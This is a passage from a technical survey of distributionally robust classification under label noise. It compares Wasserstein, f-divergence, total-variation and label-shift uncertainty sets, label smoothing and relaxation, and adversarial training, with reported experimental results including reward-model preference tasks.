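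The solver that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had used took 1,165 seconds on 10,000 synthetic examples with 100 features, and the new method took 1.4 seconds. On a census dataset with 32,561 examples, the old solver took 2,993 seconds and the new method took 7. Li, Huang and So compared test accuracy on ten tasks, with $\kappa = 7$ and a radius of 0.3, and the robust model beat regularized regression on all ten by 0.06 to 0.36 points. But they describe tuning only for the robust model, and differences this small could disappear if the regularized model were tuned equally well.

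### Several classes and several sites

With more than two classes, the adversary can choose among several wrong labels. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel study this case in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*. Their method is for companies that diagnose faults in industrial equipment. The data come from several sites that cannot share them, and technicians at different sites may label the same fault differently. Each site trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central server, which combines the models from all the sites.

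The loss is a multiclass version of the hinge loss that compares the score of the correct class with the best score among the others. Each site has its own Wasserstein ball, and its training problem closely resembles the two-class program. Each example contributes either its loss under its own label or its largest loss under any other label minus $\lambda\kappa$, whichever is greater. The multiplier $\lambda$ must be at least the dual norm of the difference between any two classes' weights. All label changes have the same cost, so changing a fault's label to that of a similar fault costs as much as changing it to that of a healthy machine.

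To prevent the server from inferring individual records, each site adds random noise to the model before sending it. It also adds noise to its own $\lambda$. One record can change $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to $\kappa$, so for a given step size, a higher flipping cost requires more noise for the same privacy.

Unlike the earlier experiments, these include known label errors. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel flipped 15% of the training labels in simulated pump data and 10% in five public datasets, and left the test labels of the public datasets clean. On the pump data, the robust method was the best of the three private methods whenever the privacy noise was low enough for any of them to work. On the public datasets it came first on three out of five. Its score on Seeds, a dataset of wheat varieties, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 and 0.62 for the other two. On Dermatology it came last,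 with 0.51 against 0.60 and 0.53. (The score averages over the classes a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1.)

These results do not show that allowing label flips explains the robust method's performance. All the private methods trained on flipped labels, and the robust one always had a finite $\kappa$, so it cannot be compared with a version that keeps labels fixed. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel point to the privacy noise as the explanation, because the robust method did best on the smallest datasets, where that noise is largest.

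The parameters for the pump data also do not match the rate of label errors, which was 15% for both methods. The private method used a radius of 0.1 and $\kappa = 0.5$, which lets the adversary flip up to 20% of the labels. The version without privacy noise used a radius of 0.01 and $\kappa = 2$, which allows up to 0.5%.

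## Uncertainty sets that reweight examples or fix the distribution of inputs

In the Wasserstein ball used for logistic regression, the adversary can change the label of any training input, and each change counts as a distance of $\kappa$. Other uncertainty sets measure the distance between distributions differently, which changes what the adversary can do to labels. Some sets only let it make existing input-label pairs more or less common. Others let it relabel inputs but not move them.

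### Reweighting the training examples

An f-divergence compares a new distribution $q$ with a reference $p$ through the weights $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. It averages $f(r)$ under $p$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(r) = r\log r$ gives the KL divergence. An adversary limited to an f-divergence ball of radius $\delta$ can pick any weights whose divergence is at most $\delta$, but a pair with probability zero under $p$ keeps probability zero.

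Suppose a dataset contains the same newsletter 100 times, with 95 copies labeled "legitimate" and five labeled "spam". The adversary can make the spam label more common for this newsletter by giving the five copies more weight. If all 100 copies are labeled "legitimate", the adversary cannot produce a spam label at any radius. In the earlier example with two inputs, a classifier that is certain of the clean labels has an infinite worst-case loss in the Wasserstein ball with $\kappa = 2$, but a worst-case loss of zero in a KL ball of any size.

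Most inputs in real datasets occur only once, so the adversary cannot change their labels. It can still give more weight to the examples that annotators mislabelled.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that under the zero-one loss this adversary does not affect which classifier is best. The loss takes only two values, so the adversary gains nothing by treating two misclassified examples differently. Averaging their weights leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The adversary's problem therefore has just two unknowns, the weight $r_1$ on errors and the weight $r_0$ on correct predictions. If the ordinary error rate is $e$, the adversary maximizes $e\,r_1$ subject to

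$$(1-e)f(r_0) + e f(r_1) \le \delta, \qquad (1-e)r_0 + e r_1 = 1.$$

The worst-case error rate thus depends on the classifier only through $e$. It increases with $e$ because, when errors are more common to begin with, the adversary can reach the same weighted error rate with less extreme weights and has some of its budget left over.

For an error rate of 0.05 and a KL radius of 0.02, the adversary roughly doubles the weight on errors ($r_1 \approx 1.98$) and lowers the weight on correct predictions to 0.95, which gives a worst-case error rate of about 0.10. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of 0.10 has a worst case of about 0.165, so the first classifier is better on both measures. Rankings by ordinary and worst-case error rate differ only where the worst-case rate has reached 1. With a KL radius of 0.5, this happens when the ordinary error rate is at least 0.61.

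In a Wasserstein ball, by contrast, the worst case also depends on how far the correctly classified inputs are from the decision boundary.

### Reweighting under a training loss

When training uses a loss such as cross-entropy, the adversary gives different weights to different errors. Hu and colleagues show that at least one robust classifier still predicts the most likely label under the training distribution at every input. Their theorem assumes that $f$ is differentiable, that the classifier can be any function, and that the loss treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing it leads to the most likely label at each input. The logloss, the hinge loss and cross-entropy all qualify.

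Suppose that 70% of the copies of a newsletter are labeled "legitimate" but the robust classifier predicts "spam". This prediction can be the best response only if the adversary has given more than half the weight to the copies labeled "spam". But a classifier that predicts "spam" has a lower loss on those copies than on the ones labeled "legitimate". The adversary could therefore raise the expected loss by moving some weight back to the "legitimate" copies, which would also reduce the divergence. So the adversary's weights cannot have been the worst case.

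For a restricted model and finite data, the result is weaker. With two classes, any stationary point of the reweighted problem (a point where the slope is zero, such as a minimum) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. For instance, with the logloss, the exponential KL weights described earlier and $\lambda = 1$, an example with margin $m$ has weight proportional to $e^{\ell} = 1 + e^{-m}$. The robust problem then has the same solution as minimizing the average of $e^{-m}$, the exponential loss. At a margin of $-5$, the logloss is 5.0 and the exponential loss is 148.

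The steeper loss is still classification-calibrated if the adversary gives positive weight to examples on the decision boundary, as it always does with the KL divergence. The target of training is therefore still the best classifier for the original distribution, but outliers have more influence on the result. A linear model usually can't predict the most likely label everywhere, so the steeper loss moves its boundary, mainly to fit the examples it gets most badly wrong.

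### Reweighting groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. To fix this, they have the designer sort the examples into groups and let the adversary change only how common each group is. The groups can be classes, subcategories of a class, or the times and places of data collection.

The ranking of classifiers can then change even under the zero-one loss. For the Pearson divergence, with $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, and a small enough radius $\delta$, the worst-case error rate is the average error rate plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. Take two groups of equal size and $\delta = 0.5$. A classifier with error rates of 5% and 15% has an average of 10% and a worst case of 13.5%. A classifier with an error rate of 11% in both groups has a higher average but a lower worst case, since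 both are 11%.

They compared ordinary training, reweighting individual examples and reweighting classes, using linear models, cross-entropy and a KL radius of 0.5. The worst-case columns show the error when the adversary can reweight the classes in the test data within the same radius. All figures are error rates in percent, averaged over 50 random splits.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Examples reweighted | Classes reweighted | Worst case: ordinary | Examples | Classes |
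|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| Phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
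| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Reweighting individual examples increased the ordinary error rate on all eight datasets and the worst-case error rate on five of them. Hu and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to outliers is the cause. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error rate on seven datasets, but on most of them it raised the ordinary error rate by several points. The test favours class reweighting because it uses the same groups and radius as training.

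In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) also found little benefit from reweighting individual examples. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. When they chose the settings using clean images, the error rate was 25.1% for ordinary training, 26.0% for KL reweighting and 19.5% for a Wasserstein method that perturbs inputs. This is partly because a KL ball around clean photographs contains no blurred ones, so reweighting cannot directly prepare a network for them.

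Structured sets rely on correct assumptions about what can change. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear regression when data from several environments may not be enough to determine the worst-case loss. They prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal when the data are insufficient. On gene expression data, these methods were increasingly suboptimal as the share of test data from unseen environments grew.

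### Replacing a fraction of the data

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. In a ball of radius $\delta$, the adversary can move a fraction $\delta$ of the probability to any other pairs, including ones with flipped labels. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) points out that total variation is a transport distance with an all-or-nothing cost. Every change costs 1, whether the adversary alters one pixel, flips a label or replaces the whole example.

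*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) gives the worst-case loss as

$$\delta \cdot (\text{largest loss}) + (1-\delta)\cdot(\text{average loss over the worst } 1-\delta \text{ of the data}).$$

The adversary moves probability from the data with the lowest losses to where the loss is highest. Under the zero-one loss, this replaces correct predictions with errors, so the worst-case error rate is $e + \delta$, up to a maximum of 1, and the ranking of classifiers again stays the same.

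Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature restricts the set so that the adversary can only reweight existing pairs. The largest loss is then the largest loss on the reference data. The restriction matters most for a classifier that makes no errors on those data, as the table shows.

| Ordinary error rate | KL, $\delta = 0.02$ | Total variation, restricted, $\delta = 0.05$ | Total variation, unrestricted, $\delta = 0.05$ |
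|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A single misclassified example raises the restricted worst case from zero to more than 5%, because the adversary can put the whole 5% on that example. One outlier can also determine the whole penalty with other losses. For small radii, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the worst case is the average loss plus $\delta$ times the difference between the largest and smallest losses. (Its radius is twice the $\delta$ used here.)

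Under cross-entropy, the unrestricted adversary can choose an input with a label to which the model gives almost no probability. The worst-case loss is therefore unbounded if the model can be arbitrarily confident. This happens for a linear classifier with any nonzero weight when inputs are unbounded, since the adversary can place a wrongly labelled input arbitrarily far from the boundary. The linear classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then gives every input a score of zero, as it does in a Wasserstein ball with $\kappa = 0$.

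Limiting the classifier's confidence solves this. Suppose there are two labels, and a classifier gives the recorded label a probability of $1-\eta$ on all the training data and never gives any label less than $\eta$. Its worst-case loss is $-(1-\delta)\log(1-\eta) - \delta\log\eta$, which is smallest at $\eta = \delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is 0.199, compared with 0.461 at $\eta = 0.0001$. The same $\eta$ is best against an adversary who can flip 5% of the labels and do nothing else.

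Total variation balls also become very large if they have to contain the true distribution. For $k$ possible pairs and $N$ examples, *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data* uses a radius of $\sqrt{k/N}$ when $k$ is large. A spam filter that records the presence or absence of ten keywords has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ possible pairs, so 100,000 emails give a radius of 0.14. With 30 keywords there are about two billion pairs, so any dataset with fewer emails than that gives a radius above 1, and a ball of radius 1 already contains every distribution.

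### Changing only how common each label is

A designer can make the uncertainty set smaller by holding part of the joint distribution fixed. In label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class keep their distribution. For example, a car's camera may record more pedestrians in one district than in another, while pedestrians look the same in both. The adversary can't relabel any photograph. It can only change how often each class occurs, which is group reweighting with classes as the groups.

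*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard network, ResNet-50, had an average error rate of about 24% but misclassified about 80% of the images in some classes. If those classes become more common, the overall error rate rises.

Other methods estimate the new class proportions from unlabelled test data and retrain. Zhang and colleagues wanted a single classifier for many environments, so they let the adversary choose any class proportions $\pi$ within a KL radius $r$ of the training proportions. If $r$ is infinite, the problem becomes minimizing the loss on the worst class.

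The AdvShift algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the adversary's class proportions, $\pi$. To update the network, it draws an ordinary batch of images and multiplies each image's loss by the ratio of its class's share under $\pi$ to that class's share in the training data. It then increases $\pi$ for classes with high losses. If $\pi$ has moved outside the ball, the algorithm pulls it back towards the training proportions, which avoids solving a separate constrained problem at every step. For stability, it caps the class losses used in the adversary's update at 2 and keeps every class's share above zero.

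Zhang and colleagues tested each network by computing its error rate for each class on the validation set, then finding the class proportions within various KL distances that gave the highest overall error. AdvShift lowered this worst-case error rate by up to about 2.5 points compared with ordinary training, and it also did better than training on the worst class alone. The reduction was about 8 points on the training images, so much of the gain did not carry over to new images. A training radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger values made training unstable.

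They also trained networks from the start on fixed class proportions that were the worst case for an ordinary network. This did not reduce errors on the hard classes, and it increased errors on the easy ones. They suggest that a network struggles if it has to fit difficult images too early. With AdvShift, the adversary starts from equal proportions and eventually gives the hardest classes about twice the average weight.

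They acknowledge that the radius used in training does not match the robustness the network achieves, even on the training set. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that a broad class of reweighting methods, including versions of DRO, leads to nearly the same model as ordinary training when the model is overparameterized, meaning it has more than enough parameters to fit the training data. Intuitively, once a network fits every example, the losses in all classes are close to zero, so the weights have little effect. The network in the ImageNet experiment still made errors on its training images, which may explain why reweighting helped there.

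### Keeping the inputs and changing their labels

In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farnia and Tse instead fix the distribution of inputs at its empirical value and let the adversary choose the label probabilities at each input. They limit its choices by requiring certain averages that link inputs and labels to stay within $\epsilon$ of their values in the data. For a spam filter, these could be the average count of each keyword over all emails, with the counts for legitimate emails set to zero.

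For cross-entropy, they use the maximum-entropy principle to show that the best robust rule is logistic regression, trained by minimizing the average logloss plus $\epsilon\|w\|_*$. They allow any decision rule, so the linear form is derived rather than assumed. A Wasserstein ball with infinite $\kappa$ gives exactly the same objective. An adversary who changes only inputs and one who changes only labels can therefore lead to the same classifier, and the training objective alone does not reveal which one the designer had in mind.

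However, the two adversaries flip labels in very different places. Take four equally common inputs at $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$, with labels that match their signs, and let $\epsilon = 0.1$. The entropy-maximizing adversary flips the label with probability 14% at $-1$ and $1$, and 3% at $-2$ and $2$. A flip further from zero changes the average more, so it uses more of the allowance. The logloss adversary with a fixed label-flipping cost instead starts with the example furthest from the boundary.

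For the zero-one loss, the same approach gives a new classifier, which Farnia and Tse call the maximum entropy machine. It minimizes the average of

$$\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{1-m}{2},\; -m\Big\}$$

plus the same penalty on the weights. This is a convex problem, whereas finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard. The price is a randomized prediction near the boundary. An input with a score of 0.4 gets the label $+1$ with probability $(1+0.4)/2 = 0.7$, and the randomness disappears for scores beyond 1 in either direction. Unlike in the reweighting and total variation sets, the worst-case zero-one loss no longer depends only on the ordinary error rate.

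The maximum entropy machine had a lower error rate than a support vector machine on five of six small datasets. The largest improvement was on Adult, where its error rate was 17%, compared with 22% for the support vector machine. On the sixth, a chess dataset, it did worse, with 7% compared with 3%. It had the lowest error rate of six methods on four datasets, but tied with at least one other method on three of those. The test data came from the same source as the training data, with no label changes, so these results measure ordinary accuracy and not protection against the adversary.

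*Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) develops the approach into a family of minimax risk classifiers. These classifiers cover general loss functions and provide performance guarantees computed by convex optimization.

### When the set is too large to learn from

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) keep the Wasserstein ball but remove unrealistic distributions from it. They trained the robust logistic regression of 2015 on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset. As they increased the radius, the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the more likely label, fell to 0.5 long before the radius reached the distance to the test distribution. Test performance was best at a radius of about 1% of that distance.

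This fits the earlier calculation that a radius of $\kappa/2$ makes a coin toss the best rule for any dataset with two labels. It also means that the guarantee for the true distribution does not apply at the radius cross-validation selects. On several datasets, Frogner and colleagues also found that the trained classifier performed poorly on some distributions slightly outside the ball of the chosen radius.

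Frogner and colleagues' solution uses unlabelled data, which are often plentiful. The adversary's distribution must lie in the ball around the labelled examples, its inputs must follow the distribution of the unlabelled data, and each label's frequency must lie within a given interval. They test a strong version of this interval, which uses the exact label frequencies, and a weak version, which uses 95% confidence intervals estimated from the labelled examples.

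The adversary can now do little more than choose labels for the unlabelled inputs. In the dual problem, it chooses a label for each unlabelled input and a labelled example to supply the probability, and it incurs the transport cost between that example and the newly labelled input. If an unlabelled email closely resembles a labelled legitimate one, the transport cost of calling it legitimate is almost zero. The transport cost of calling it spam is either the penalty for flipping a label or the distance to a labelled spam email. The limits on label frequencies stop the adversary from choosing the more harmful label for every input.

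They compared the two methods on 14 datasets, with the radius just large enough for the ball to contain the full data distribution. On 13 of them, the ordinary Wasserstein method gave both labels equal probability and guaranteed nothing better than chance, even with 1,000 labelled examples. The classifiers that used unlabelled data made useful predictions and had meaningful guarantees on all 14, at sample sizes where the ordinary method failed. The strong version could do this with fewer labelled examples than the weak one.

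In practice, a designer can't compute this radius because it depends on unavailable labels. Frogner and colleagues found that test performance stayed flat as the radius grew, until confidence suddenly dropped. They suggest using the largest radius at which the classifier remains confident, for example with a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled data. A radius that is too small is easy to detect, because no distribution then satisfies all the constraints and the dual objective falls without limit.

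The method needs unlabelled data that resemble the inputs the classifier will face. It offers no guarantee if an attacker alters those inputs or if their distribution shifts after training. It is also slow for large labelled datasets, because every training step compares the sampled unlabelled inputs with all the labelled examples.

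## Neural networks trained against worst-case labels

A neural network can be trained against worst-case labels without searching for them if the inputs stay fixed and each training example has its own label budget. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) let the adversary move a share $\alpha$ of the probability from each recorded label to any other classes. The allowed labels for each example form a total variation ball of radius $\alpha$ around the recorded label.

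### The loss on the worst label

Let $q_k$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$, and let $y$ be the recorded label. The expected cross-entropy is linear in the label probabilities, so the adversary does best by moving the whole share to the class with the lowest predicted probability. The loss on one example becomes

$$(1-\alpha)(-\log q_y) + \alpha \max_k\,(-\log q_k).$$

If the recorded label has the lowest probability, the adversary moves nothing and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Hanselle and colleagues take the maximum over the other classes only, so their adversary always moves the full share, even when this lowers the loss.

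Suppose the model can give any probabilities and each input occurs once. Because the adversary targets the least likely class, the model does best by dividing the remaining probability equally among the $K-1$ wrong classes. The loss is then

$$-(1-\alpha)\log q_y - \alpha\log\frac{1-q_y}{K-1},$$

which is smallest at $q_y = 1-\alpha$, provided that $\alpha \le 1 - 1/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best prediction is 0.9 for the recorded label and 0.011 for each of the others. Its loss is 0.545, the largest entropy that any label distribution in the ball can have, as the theorem for cross-entropy requires.

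An ordinary error rate of $e$ becomes $e + \alpha(1-e)$, so the ranking of classifiers by error rate stays the same, as with the total variation ball over whole examples. The best classifier changes only in its confidence, as in the two-input example.

### Label smoothing and label relaxation

Label smoothing replaces each recorded label with a fixed distribution that puts $1-\alpha$ on that label and $\alpha/(K-1)$ on each of the others. (Some versions spread $\alpha$ over all $K$ classes.) The best prediction under smoothing is this distribution, which is also the best prediction under the worst-case loss. Smoothing corresponds to an adversary who must commit before seeing the network and so spreads $\alpha$ evenly over the other classes, while the worst-case loss corresponds to one who sees the network first and puts all of $\alpha$ on one class.

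With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the smoothed and worst-case losses are identical whenever the recorded label is the more likely one. With more classes, they differ during training whenever the network gives unequal probabilities to the wrong classes. Suppose an image is labeled "cat", and the network gives 0.9 to cat, 0.085 to dog, 0.001 to truck and 0.002 to each of seven other classes. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing gives truck's logit a gradient of −0.010 and the seven others −0.009 each, so training raises all eight. The worst-case loss gives truck's logit a gradient of −0.099 and the seven others 0.002 each, so training raises truck's logit much more and slightly lowers the others. Once truck is no longer the least likely class, the adversary switches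 to another class.

Label relaxation, which Lienen and Hüllermeier proposed in 2021, is optimistic. Any prediction that gives the recorded label a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ has zero loss. For other predictions, the loss is the KL divergence from the nearest distribution that meets this condition. The table compares the losses for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Smoothing | Worst-case labels | Relaxation |
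|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the recorded label, rest equal | 0.693 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.368 |
| 0.9, rest equal | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 |
| 0.9, rest as in the cat example | 0.105 | 0.682 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0.99, rest equal | 0.010 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0 |

Relaxation stops rewarding confidence above 0.9, whereas smoothing and worst-case labels penalize it. But relaxation helps little when a label is completely wrong. If the network gives such a label a probability of 0.01, relaxation lowers the loss only from 4.61 to 3.82.

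Hanselle and colleagues reject a pessimistic version of relaxation that maximizes the KL divergence, because it grows without bound as the predicted probability of the least likely class approaches zero. They use the worst-case cross-entropy instead. However, the two losses differ only by a constant that depends on $\alpha$, so they have the same gradients and both are unbounded.

### Using label changes to defend against input changes

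Goibert and Dohmatob use the label adversary for a different purpose, as a cheap defence against perturbed images. With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, they rewrite the worst-case loss as

$$-\log q_y + \alpha\,\big(z_y - \min_k z_k\big).$$

Label smoothing uses the average logit of the wrong classes instead of the minimum. With two classes, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the margin when the margin is positive. The logistic regression program, where all examples share one budget, penalizes only margins above $\lambda\kappa$.

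Label smoothing reduces a network's gradients, but this alone does not mean that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the prediction, as some have argued, because the gaps between logits shrink too. Halving every logit, for example, halves both the gradients and the gap that the attacker has to close, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same. For linear models with squared loss, Hanselle and colleagues prove that smoothing the labels from $\pm 1$ to $\pm(1-\alpha)$ multiplies all the optimal weights by $1-\alpha$, which leaves every predicted class and every distance to the boundary unchanged. Smoothing can change the shape of a neural network's boundary, so it could make the network more robust, but this needs evidence.

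Goibert and Dohmatob trained networks on unperturbed images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared four ways of moving the share $\alpha$: evenly, to the least likely class, to unlikely classes under a softer version of that rule, and to the most likely wrong class. All four improved accuracy under attack by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, but accuracy sometimes remained low. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under a one-step attack with a limit of 0.05 was 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. They concede in a footnote that more iterations of one attack would have broken the models in two of their set-ups.

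Later work supports this suspicion. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, because attacks can defeat it with larger steps, restarts and different starting points. The likely explanation is gradient masking, in which the loss surface near the training data is too flat or jagged for an attack to follow, even though successful perturbations exist within the limit. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately constructs an example in which adversarial training with heavy smoothing had high clean accuracy and looked more robust to standard iterative attacks, but part of the apparent robustness came from masking. The paper also accepts that some smoothing can help adversarial training and that recent leading methods use it.

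### Bilateral adversarial training

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, perturb the image and the label together. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds random noise to the image, then takes one gradient step towards the most likely wrong class, within the perturbation limit.
2. It moves a share $\epsilon_y$ of the label to the wrong classes, with more for the less likely ones.
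3. It updates the network on the perturbed image with the perturbed label.

With $v_k = -\log q_k$ and $v_{\min}$ for the smallest such value among the wrong classes, wrong class $k$ receives

$$\epsilon_y\,\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\sum_{j\neq y}(v_j - v_{\min} + \gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, this is label smoothing. The algorithm makes $\epsilon_y$ as large as possible while keeping the recorded label's share at least $\beta$ times the largest other share. With ten classes and $\beta = 9$, it moves between 10% and 50% of the label.

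In the cat example, the perturbed label is 0.57 for cat, 0.063 for truck, 0.053 for each of the seven other classes and almost nothing for dog. This is much closer to smoothing that leaves out dog than to the exact worst case, which would put all the moved probability on truck. The label also works well with the image attack, because the attack moves the image towards dog and the label doesn't train the network to predict dog.

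The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and let the attack change each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent under attacks with 1, 7 and 20 gradient steps. "Multi-step" is Wang and Zhang's reproduction of adversarial training with a seven-step attack, which they used as their baseline.

| Image attack in training | Labels in training | Clean | 1 step | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
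| One-step | recorded | 89.9 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| One-step | smoothed, $\epsilon_y = 0.5$ | 91.1 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 53.3 |
| One-step | perturbed, $\beta = 9$ | 90.7 | 69.6 | 59.9 | 55.3 |
| Multi-step | recorded | 88.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| Multi-step | perturbed, $\beta = 9$ | 86.8 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 53.2 |

Under the 20-step attack, perturbing the labels adds 11.9 points to one-step training. Plain smoothing provides 9.9 of these, so choosing the labels adversarially adds only 2.0. Even this comparison is confounded, because smoothing always moved half of the label and the adversarial version usually moved less.

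The results were weaker on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, a model trained with perturbed labels had 20.6% accuracy under a 100-step attack based on the margin between classes, compared with 24.5% for the multi-step baseline. On ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255, the largest network's accuracy fell from 19.8% to 7.4% when the attack was lengthened from 10 steps to 100.

### Did the robustness hold?

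Wang and Zhang checked for gradient masking by attacking their CIFAR-10 model with images that fooled other networks. These attacks were weaker than direct ones, whereas with masking they are often stronger. They also ran 1,000-step attacks on their best model, which they had trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 61.4% when the attack used the cross-entropy loss and 59.3% when it used the margin loss.

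Some of their own results were less reassuring. When the attack went from 20 to 100 steps, the best model lost 3.2 points of accuracy and the multi-step baseline lost only 0.4. In another test, accuracy under the original Carlini–Wagner attack was 65.4% with one common setting and 88.2% with another, so a poorly tuned attack could greatly overstate robustness.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists the model at 92.8% clean accuracy and about 29% under AutoAttack, a later attack, with the same limit of 8/255. That is half the accuracy measured with the 1,000-step attacks, and lower than the 42.5% that Bui and colleagues measured for ordinary PGD training. Most of the model's apparent advantage therefore came from the failure of the earlier attacks. Because the leaderboard tests the whole method, it does not show how much of that failure was due to the labels and how much to training with a single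 step and a small limit.

### Choosing a stance for each stage

Hanselle and colleagues split robust training into four stages, so that a designer can treat inputs and labels differently:

- The first stage enriches the data by adding noise to inputs or by Mixup, which averages pairs of examples together with their labels.
- The second moves each input to raise or lower its loss.
- The third changes the labels: smoothing is neutral, relaxation optimistic and the worst-case label loss pessimistic.
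- The fourth gives more weight to examples with high losses (pessimistic) or low losses (optimistic), using the exponential weights of KL reweighting.

A designer who distrusts the annotators and expects attacks on images after deployment can combine relaxed labels with worst-case inputs. Each stage has its own strength setting, so label and input changes do not share a budget as they would in a Wasserstein ball. The stages also run one after another, so they only approximate an adversary who chooses the input and label together.

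For linear least squares, some of the techniques are redundant. Adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs adds $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the average loss, and the result is ridge regression. Training against the worst case in a small Wasserstein ball over inputs adds a penalty proportional to the size of the weights times the average absolute error. Smoothing only rescales the weights, and Mixup does not change the solution. If the mixing weight is uniform between 0 and 1, the Mixup loss is two thirds of the ordinary loss plus one third of the squared average error. Ordinary least squares with an intercept has an average error of zero, so it minimizes both terms.

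These results apply to each technique used alone. If the designer also adds input noise, smoothing still doesn't change the predicted classes, because the ridge solution is also proportional to the labels. But noise has a stronger effect when added after Mixup, because Mixup shrinks the ordinary loss by a third and leaves the penalty on the weights unchanged.

### Results on images and reward models

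In one set of experiments, Hanselle and colleagues trained small models on tabular data and on fixed features from large pretrained networks. The image tasks included Waterbirds, where backgrounds give misleading clues about the type of bird. Another task was reward modelling, in which a model scores two responses by an AI assistant and predicts which one a human annotator preferred. They trained this model on preferences about helpfulness and tested it on preferences about harmlessness.

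Every method had 50 tuning trials, and the joint search could combine all the stages. The table shows results on shifted test data, with settings chosen on validation data from the same shifted source. Accuracy is in percent, and the tail loss is the average loss on the tenth of test examples with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, accuracy | Reward model, accuracy | Reward model, tail loss |
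|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9 | 61.2 | 0.906 |
| Label smoothing | 79.3 | 63.1 | 0.862 |
| Label relaxation | 78.7 | 63.1 | 0.727 |
| Reweighting, pessimistic | 81.1 | 67.3 | 0.697 |
| Moving inputs, optimistic | 71.4 | 68.7 | 0.938 |
| Joint search | 80.2 | 71.3 | 0.695 |

The joint search produced the most accurate reward model, scoring 10 points higher than the one from ordinary training. Its lead over optimistic inputs is less certain, because that method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across runs. In an analysis of three components, smoothing contributed least to accuracy on its own, but its interaction with pessimistic reweighting had the largest effect.

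The joint search achieved a tail loss of almost exactly $\log 2 = 0.693$, which is the loss on every example for a model that gives both responses a probability of one half. The search tuned separately for each measure, so the model with the lowest tail loss need not be the accurate one, and its predictions may be close to one half. Smoothing shows the same tendency, since the search chose $\alpha = 0.3$ on both image tasks and the reward task when tuning for tail loss, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 when tuning for the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

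The gains also did not appear without access to shifted data. When settings were chosen and tested on helpfulness preferences, ordinary training, smoothing and relaxation each reached 76.6% accuracy, and the joint search reached 76.5%. In a second set of experiments, no technique at any strength lowered the reward model's validation loss on helpfulness data by more than 0.0001.

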